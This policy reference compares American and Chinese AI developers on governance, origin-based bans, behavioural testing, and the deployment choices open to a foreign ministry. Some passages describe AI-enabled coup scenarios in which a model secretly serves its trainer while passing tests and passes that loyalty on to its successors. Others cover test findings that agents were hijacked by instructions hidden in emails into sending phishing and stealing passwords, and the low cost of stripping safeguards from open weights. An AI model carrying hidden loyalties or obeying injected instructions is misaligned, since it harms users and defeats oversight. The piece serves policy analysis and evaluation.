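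At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds special shares that give him about 60 per cent of the votes, so the other shareholders can't remove him. Liang Wenfeng has similar control over DeepSeek. In this respect, Meta is run more like DeepSeek than like Anthropic. The important difference is that the Chinese Communist Party could remove Liang, while nobody has comparable power over Zuckerberg. The party's power limits Liang's freedom without making DeepSeek accountable to its users.

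### Seizing power with few helpers

Who controls a company matters much more if its AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal might stop a coup. In their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways a small group could seize power, and a plot might combine them.

- A leader replaces people with AI systems that openly obey that leader alone. A president could do this with a military, for example, or a chief executive with a company's staff.
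- Someone trains a model to serve them secretly while it behaves normally in tests. If AI does most of the company's research, the model can build the same loyalty into its successors, which the army and government then adopt because they are the best available.
- A few people keep the strongest model to themselves and run many copies without safeguards, to plan, hack and persuade on a scale that nobody else can match.

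Both fears in the Pentagon dispute fit this account. Michael worried that a developer would hide something in a military model, and Amodei worried that a government would use obedient machines against its own people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup no matter who gives the order, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and prevent any small group from having sole access to the most capable systems.

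The argument depends on AI that can replace most human staff, and on governments that rely on it heavily. Competition gives some protection, because while several companies have models of similar strength, a plotter at one of them would face defenders using the others' models. A long lead improves safety in the race models by giving a careful developer time to test, but it would also give an ambitious developer a period in which nobody could resist it. Anyone who wants one American company or one national project to be far ahead therefore needs to say who would control it.

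A rule that models must refuse unlawful orders would also be hard to write. A model in a weapon would have to judge within seconds whether an order was lawful, while American courts have spent months considering whether Hegseth's orders were lawful. A narrow rule, such as refusing to fire on protesters or to arrest members of Congress, would be easier to test, but a president could ask the developer for a version of the model without it.

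### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, deals with part of this problem. According to the Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

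Outside auditors could help guard against a plot inside a company. They could check who had used its strongest model without safeguards, compare training records with the finished model, and ask why a few people had access that others lacked. Secret plans are riskier for plotters when outsiders can inspect the records. Chinese regulators test models for forbidden content, but those tests would not reveal, for example, that a model secretly served its developer's founder.

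Financial auditing has shown the same weaknesses. A business that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, until Enron collapsed in 2001. An internal safety team has an even harder job, because it may have to report on the executive who sets its budget. OpenAI's superintelligence safety team lasted only about a year. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that drops its auditor might suffer only bad publicity.

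The accord also does little about misuse by the government itself, because the White House oversees it. If auditors found that a company had built a model loyal to the president, they would need someone other than the White House to tell. A law that required them to report to Congress as well, and protected employees who spoke to the auditors, would address this better than a promise to the president.

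### Nationality as a proxy for governance

Someone who prefers American developers can accept all these failings and still think nationality is a reasonable guide. A foreign buyer cannot study every company's shareholder agreements, but it can see whether a country has competitive elections, independent courts and a free press. These institutions limit what a bad chief executive or minister can get away with, and they make the public more likely to find out about misconduct.

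The Anthropic dispute supports this view. Anthropic refused the head of its country's armed forces, explained its reasons in the newspapers, and stayed in business. It also had help that nobody in China could have given Jack Ma. A judge made the government hand over its internal memo and then explained publicly what was wrong with it. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in briefs to the Washington court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

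But the protection was slow and incomplete. The Washington ruling came seven months after the ban and left Anthropic shut out of defence work. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues in its request for a rehearing that the decision puts American businesses at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon. Anthropic has billions of dollars and excellent lawyers, but a start-up with one large government customer might have signed rather than refuse.

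Nationality also does little to help a buyer choose between American companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta answer to the same courts and voters, but they have very different owners and boards and took different positions on how the Pentagon could use their models. A buyer who cares about those differences has to look at each company.

Nationality is weakest as a proxy for a developer's governance when the people affected live outside the United States, because American courts and elections do little to protect them. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected Americans, but its terms expressly allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, so a foreign government could gain nothing from the limit.

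Democratic governments do not always use AI democratically. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six surveillance, policing and targeting systems, including American number-plate cameras, British facial recognition vans, Israel's Lavender targeting system and the policing platform in Xinjiang. In both democracies and autocracies, it found features that make abuse easier, such as pooled government data, gaps in regulation, and human checks that staff ignored, though the combinations differed. The researchers had expected these features to vary greatly between political systems.

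The study deliberately chose controversial systems and did not compare how much harm they caused, so it doesn't show that a British van is as bad as mass detention in Xinjiang. It does show that a buyer can't assume good safeguards just because a developer is based in a democracy. Sania and colleagues also found that when companies and agencies share responsibility for a system, it can escape oversight because each participant can blame another. That arrangement is common in democracies, where a private company may own the cameras, a city may pay for them, and police from another jurisdiction may search the images.

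## How do governments and companies choose between developers now?

The US government excludes AI suppliers mainly because of where they come from. It also tests how Chinese models behave and asks sellers to promise political neutrality, but these steps have had less effect on what it buys. Companies mostly choose on price and quality, and a growing number of American companies build on Chinese models. Many countries without a frontier developer deal with both powers while looking for ways to avoid depending on either.

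### Where the developer comes from

Governments began restricting DeepSeek within days of its R1 model's success in January 2025. Italy's data-protection authority blocked the app because the company had not properly explained what it did with people's data. Taiwan and Australia barred it from government devices on security grounds. South Korea suspended new downloads in February after its privacy regulator found that the app was passing user data to other companies, and allowed them again in April after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

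Italy and South Korea objected to something DeepSeek did, so the company could satisfy them by changing it. A developer cannot do that when a rule excludes it because of where it comes from, as the American defence act for 2026 does. The act became law in December 2025. It prohibits the Pentagon from using or buying AI from DeepSeek, from High-Flyer (the hedge fund that created it), or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI laws, says the Pentagon had 30 days to remove such systems and contractors must keep them out of defence work. The defence secretary can grant exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*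 (2025).

The same act requires the Pentagon to write a standard method for assessing the AI models it uses. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that the method isn't due until June 2027, and the assessments of major systems not until January 2028. The department therefore has two years to find out how its other models behave, though it had a month to remove DeepSeek. An origin test is attractive mainly because it is fast. Officials can usually look up who owns a developer, and the answer still applies when that developer releases its next model.

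The test gets harder to apply once someone has adapted a Chinese model and given it another name. In March 2026 Anysphere, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor, acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The law firm Freshfields warns defence contractors that they will have to investigate the origins and ownership of the AI they use. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China, both chaired by Republicans, examined Anysphere, Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash. In their November report, they compare Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. They argue that adapted models will be much harder to find than radios on a tower.

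Congress has not extended the ban to the whole government. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would bar federal agencies from using AI from companies like DeepSeek unless Congress and the White House budget office approved it, according to MeriTalk. As of 3 August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted AI bill, a law on sexual deepfakes. In October the Department of Homeland Security acted without Congress and ordered DeepSeek's technology off the systems of all civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

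That order covers only one company, and the leading Chinese open-weight model now comes from another, Moonshot. The order may still influence private buyers. Experts quoted in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expect software firms and cloud providers to take it into account, which makes sense for any company that hopes to sell to the government.

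A ban on using a model also doesn't protect against other people who use it. The House report describes attacks on several large South Korean banks in the autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The banks would have been just as exposed if nobody in South Korea's government had installed DeepSeek. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) argues that neither banning advanced Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests.

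Developers apply origin tests to their customers too. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from China or other countries where it doesn't offer its models. It had already refused customers inside China, so the change mainly affected foreign subsidiaries, such as a Singapore company with a Chinese parent. Anthropic said such companies could be required to share data with Chinese intelligence services or help them in other ways. The policy costs Anthropic some revenue, reportedly in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, but also keeps Claude's answers from companies that might train competing models on them. It can't stop customers who lie about their ownership, and five months later Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts.

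### How the model behaves

Behavioural tests measure what a model does, regardless of who made it. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has published the most useful series of such tests on Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found the wide gap in resistance to misuse described earlier. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were also 12 times as likely as American ones to be hijacked. An agent is hijacked when it obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in material it reads, such as an email, instead of obeying its user. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

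The evaluation also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) four times as often as the American models did. In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with an expanded set of questions. Its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so a ministry using the model in Spanish would hardly have noticed the problem.

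CAISI's later reports show that conclusions about one Chinese developer don't carry over to another. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that public hijacking attacks never worked on the model, which Z.ai released in June 2026. When CAISI used an automated system to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as closed American ones. It also refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. But it never refused when CAISI asked it, without mentioning a criminal purpose, to build an attack on a known software flaw.

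Kimi K3 didn't refuse this kind of work either. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American testers told it to attack a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in.

| Model and date of publication | Ability | Security and refusals | Party narratives |
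|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Well behind on software and cyber tasks | Hijacked 12 times as often as American models | Four times as many as American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Behind GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on software and cyber tasks | Not reported | 26% in Chinese, 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About 8 months behind | Not reported | Not reported |
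| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released about 6 months earlier | No public hijacking attack worked; did not refuse to build exploits | Not reported |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Reached step 17 of 32 in the network attack on average; best American models reached 28.5 | Did not refuse to build exploits | Not reported |

These results are already out of date. The House report says that CAISI's parent agency has since named a newer Z.ai model the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

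### How good are CAISI's tests?

CAISI (2026) explains how it turns test scores into months. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and assumes that model *i* solves task *j* with probability

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty match. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of tasks that V4 would solve half the time. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, whereas on the tests DeepSeek chose, it matched models only two months old. CAISI's result is more reliable, because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the scores and included some that are not public.

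CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag gives five subjects equal weight, but the gap varies widely between them. V4 scored 96 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 99 per cent for GPT-5.5, but an estimated 32 per cent against 71 per cent on hacking puzzles. A buyer who cares about only one subject would find a much longer or shorter lag.

The security comparisons have a different weakness. They don't show that American developers train their models to refuse more reliably, since some of the refusals may come from filters. CAISI tested the safeguards of closed American models with the developers' filters switched on, but it downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own servers. It warns that the Chinese developers' own services might give different results. The comparison is fair for a buyer choosing between an American service and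 a downloaded Chinese model.

Politics has affected the presentation more obviously than the numbers. The September 2025 announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates", and reported that one American model did similar work for 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best. But in May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's V4 cost less than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. An agency set on making Chinese models look bad would not have published that finding or the good results for GLM-5.2.

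CAISI's omissions are now a bigger concern. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI is supposed to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and party talking points, but none of its three reports between May and July 2026 gives results on either. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, asked the Commerce Department in August why it had stopped publishing such results. He also complained of upheaval in CAISI's leadership. The White House removed one head in April after four days, and the next resigned in July after three months. Hsiao (2026) relays a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the abilities of leading models, although reports on Chinese models continued to appear.

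The gap is a problem for anyone who wants to choose a model by its values. The US government has the staff and computing power to ask Kimi K3 about Taiwan in five languages, and it has published a method for doing so, but a foreign ministry now has to run the tests itself. NIST reports that CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole US government, test models before agencies buy them. Publishing the results would help foreign buyers as well.

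### What the developer promises

President Trump's order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", applies a test of values to American developers by allowing federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. A model must be truthful, which includes indicating when the evidence is uncertain. It must also be neutral, so its developer may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order itself isn't politically neutral, because its main example of a harmful ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion.

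The White House budget office told agencies in December 2025 how to apply the order. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and they must write the two principles into new contracts for language models. A seller must at least provide its acceptable use policy, a description of the model and its limits, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. If a seller breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the seller for the cost of removing the model. The budget office didn't set a passing score, so agencies largely rely on the seller's description of its own product.

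The order's test may exclude very little. In July 2025 users found that Grok was looking up Elon Musk's opinions. Consumer groups argued that it plainly failed the test, but in September GSA offered it to federal agencies for 42 cents each.

Agencies could ask developers for evidence of political even-handedness instead of promises. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of whether a model treats paired requests equally well, such as one for an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and one for an essay in favour of the Republicans'. Claude, Gemini and Grok scored between 94 and 97 per cent, GPT-5 scored 89, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic used its own model as the judge, so another organisation should repeat the test before anyone relies on the ranking. Despite its model's high score, Trump called Anthropic "woke" when he banned it from federal agencies in February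 2026, though the dispute was about the company's limits on military use.

The order could in principle have dealt with Chinese models too. A model that denies that detention camps exist in Xinjiang is untruthful, so an agency could reject it and still accept a retrained copy that answers correctly. Washington instead excluded DeepSeek by origin, which is simpler to enforce but gives no one a reason to fix the model.

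### What American companies use

The Associated Press's *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (July 2026) called AI China's "hot new product in the United States". In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap. Companies that can afford American models are therefore choosing Chinese ones for routine work.

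Nobody knows how many American start-ups use Chinese models. In 2025 Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz guessed that a start-up using open-weight models had an 80 per cent chance of using a Chinese one. Many people misreported this as 80 per cent of all American start-ups using Chinese models. Casado later explained that only 20 to 30 per cent of start-ups used open-weight models, which would put the share using Chinese ones at 16 to 24 per cent.

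OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of models, has better data. Its study with the same investment firm, published in December 2025, found that Chinese open-weight models handled an average of 13 per cent of its weekly traffic over a year, and nearly 30 per cent in some weeks. Its customers are mostly programmers who switch models easily, so the share among ordinary companies was probably lower. Downloads vary even more from model to model. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and September 2025, according to CAISI, but Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 had.

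The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy, but accepts that much of this use is hard to track. The inquiry also considered whether American firms have to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The chairmen concluded that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model at the price and performance buyers want. Ability is no longer the main obstacle, since Amazon's Ergo was only 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December on the index described earlier, a gap many companies would not notice in customer service.

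The chairmen's warning about dependence has some substance. They report that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company can usually keep using a model it downloaded under the old licence, but it may have to pay for the next version or go without.

### What the two powers offer everyone else

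In July 2025 President Trump also ordered a programme to export American AI in complete packages. Groups of companies propose packages that include chips, data-centre equipment, cloud services, models, security measures and applications for purposes such as farming or medicine. The Commerce Department chooses which ones to back, and federal agencies can support them with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. Buyers get a working system without assembling it themselves, but they depend on American suppliers for every part of it.

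Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, presented this in New Delhi in February 2026 as a kind of sovereignty, in which a country uses the best available technology to benefit its own people. He said the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI. Since then, Washington's June cut-off of Anthropic's newest models and its November chip rule have made the offer less attractive. Because the chip rule can exempt American companies' own facilities, countries such as Indonesia and Brazil may find it easier to rent from an American data centre than to build their own.

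China offers other countries open-weight models and a role in setting AI rules. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) lists China's 2023 governance initiative, its 2024 plan to help other countries build AI skills, and its 2025 global action plan. In 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. Its talk of development and inclusion has won it diplomatic support in developing countries.

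Chinese AI standards can include political requirements. Wong and Fedasiuk cite a safety benchmark from a Chinese government research academy that checks answers about "sensitive politics", including territory and history. If other countries adopted such standards, American companies might have to meet them to sell there. For this reason, they want Washington to take part in the international talks, though they concede that China's diplomacy may be mostly for show. So far, the evidence that other countries use Chinese models is stronger than the evidence that they copy Chinese rules.

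Both governments also train foreign workers. *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* (Mbachu, 2026) describes an American-sponsored centre in Burkina Faso that teaches young people to use American technology, and a college in eastern China where trainees from Indonesia and Laos learn about industrial automation and the Chinese view of AI. People tend to keep using the tools they learned on, so this training may influence later purchases more than a diplomatic plan does.

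People in many countries have little trust in either the United States or China to regulate AI. In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries and found that a median of 53 per cent of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. The question was about regulation rather than products, and people may have been judging each government in general. The result still suggests that a government could reject both American and Chinese AI without upsetting its voters.

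In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) argues that the rest of the world has little say in how developers build and test AI. Few governments can afford to build their own frontier model, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and need replacing within a year. Switzerland's Apertus and France's Mistral are more independent than the leading American and Chinese models, but less capable.

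It is cheaper to adapt another developer's open-weight model, often a Chinese one. Singapore's national programme for South-East Asian languages, SEA-LION, had built on models from Meta and Google, but in November 2025 it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen. The United Arab Emirates, a close American partner, also built its K2 Think reasoning model on Qwen. Both countries control their copies and can tune them, but they still rely on a foreign developer for the expensive first stage of training.

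### One Chinese model, three ways to run it

Suppose the ministry from the start of this reference wants to use Kimi K3 for drafting. It could subscribe to Moonshot's service, download the weights and run them unchanged, or retrain a copy. Running the model on its own servers would bring the benefits below only if the ministry stopped the model from sending anything out over the internet.

| Risk | Moonshot's servers | Unaltered local copy | Retrained local copy |
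|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot can read the ministry's drafts | Yes | No | No |
| Moonshot or Beijing can cut off access | Yes | No | No |
| Censorship and slant on Chinese politics | From training and filters | From training only | Less, if tests confirm it |
| Weak refusal of dangerous requests | Yes | Yes | Yes, possibly weaker |
| Hidden flaws from training | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Dependence on Moonshot for better versions | Yes | Yes | Yes, with retraining each time |

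An origin test would treat all three forms much the same. The Pentagon could not buy Kimi K3 in any of them without an exception, unless lawyers decided that it had been retrained enough to count as another developer's model. This result makes sense for the first column, where a Chinese company would hold unpublished regulations and China's government could demand them. It is harder to justify for the other two, because the law lets Beijing compel Moonshot but gives it no control over the ministry's server.

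A behavioural test separates developers better, provided a ministry tests the exact version it will use. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) shows why such tests need care. It compared Moonshot's own service, which had a filter, with the published weights on another company's servers, which had none. But the model also wrote out its reasoning only on Moonshot's service, so nobody can tell whether the filter or the reasoning caused a change in the answers.

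Retraining can remove a good deal of censorship. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that researchers got the answer that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps in China from a DeepSeek model, and the opposite answer from another model distilled from it. Open weights also allow users to strip out a model's safeguards, which the House report estimates would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. A careless attempt to remove political refusals could also weaken the refusals that the ministry wants to keep.

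Hidden flaws, such as the coding triggers described earlier, are the hardest to rule out. No one has publicly proved that a Chinese developer has planted one, but a ministry that let Kimi K3 write software for a power grid should have people and other programs check the code. For drafts of public notices, having an official read them before publication is probably enough.

Moonshot's service is at a disadvantage on stated values because Chinese rules require it to uphold "core socialist values". A retrained copy also reflects the ministry's choices, so the ministry would have to write down its own standard and show that the copy meets it.

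### The same steps with an American model

If the ministry subscribed to Claude or GPT instead, it would face the first two risks again. The company could read the ministry's drafts, and the US government could order the company to cut off its access. American law gives the ministry little protection against either, though the ministry would be more likely to learn the reason from a newspaper or a court.

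Downloading an American open-weight model, such as Amazon's Ergo, would remove both risks, as downloading Kimi does. The model would be a few months behind the best Chinese open-weight model. The ministry would probably meet far fewer refusals about Tiananmen or Taiwan, but it should still check answers in Chinese, because American models have learned from Chinese state media too. It could also retrain its copy to write better in the country's language or follow its legal system, which an American company has little reason to do for a small country.

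A ministry that ran a model in its own building would still face hidden flaws and depend on updates. It would also lose the filters that make hosted American models better at refusing dangerous requests, since those run on the developer's servers, and anyone with access to the copy could train away its built-in refusals. If the ministry is worried about spying or a sudden cut-off, moving the model into its own building would help more than switching from a Chinese service to an American one. If it is worried about what the model says on Chinese politics, choosing an American model would help more.
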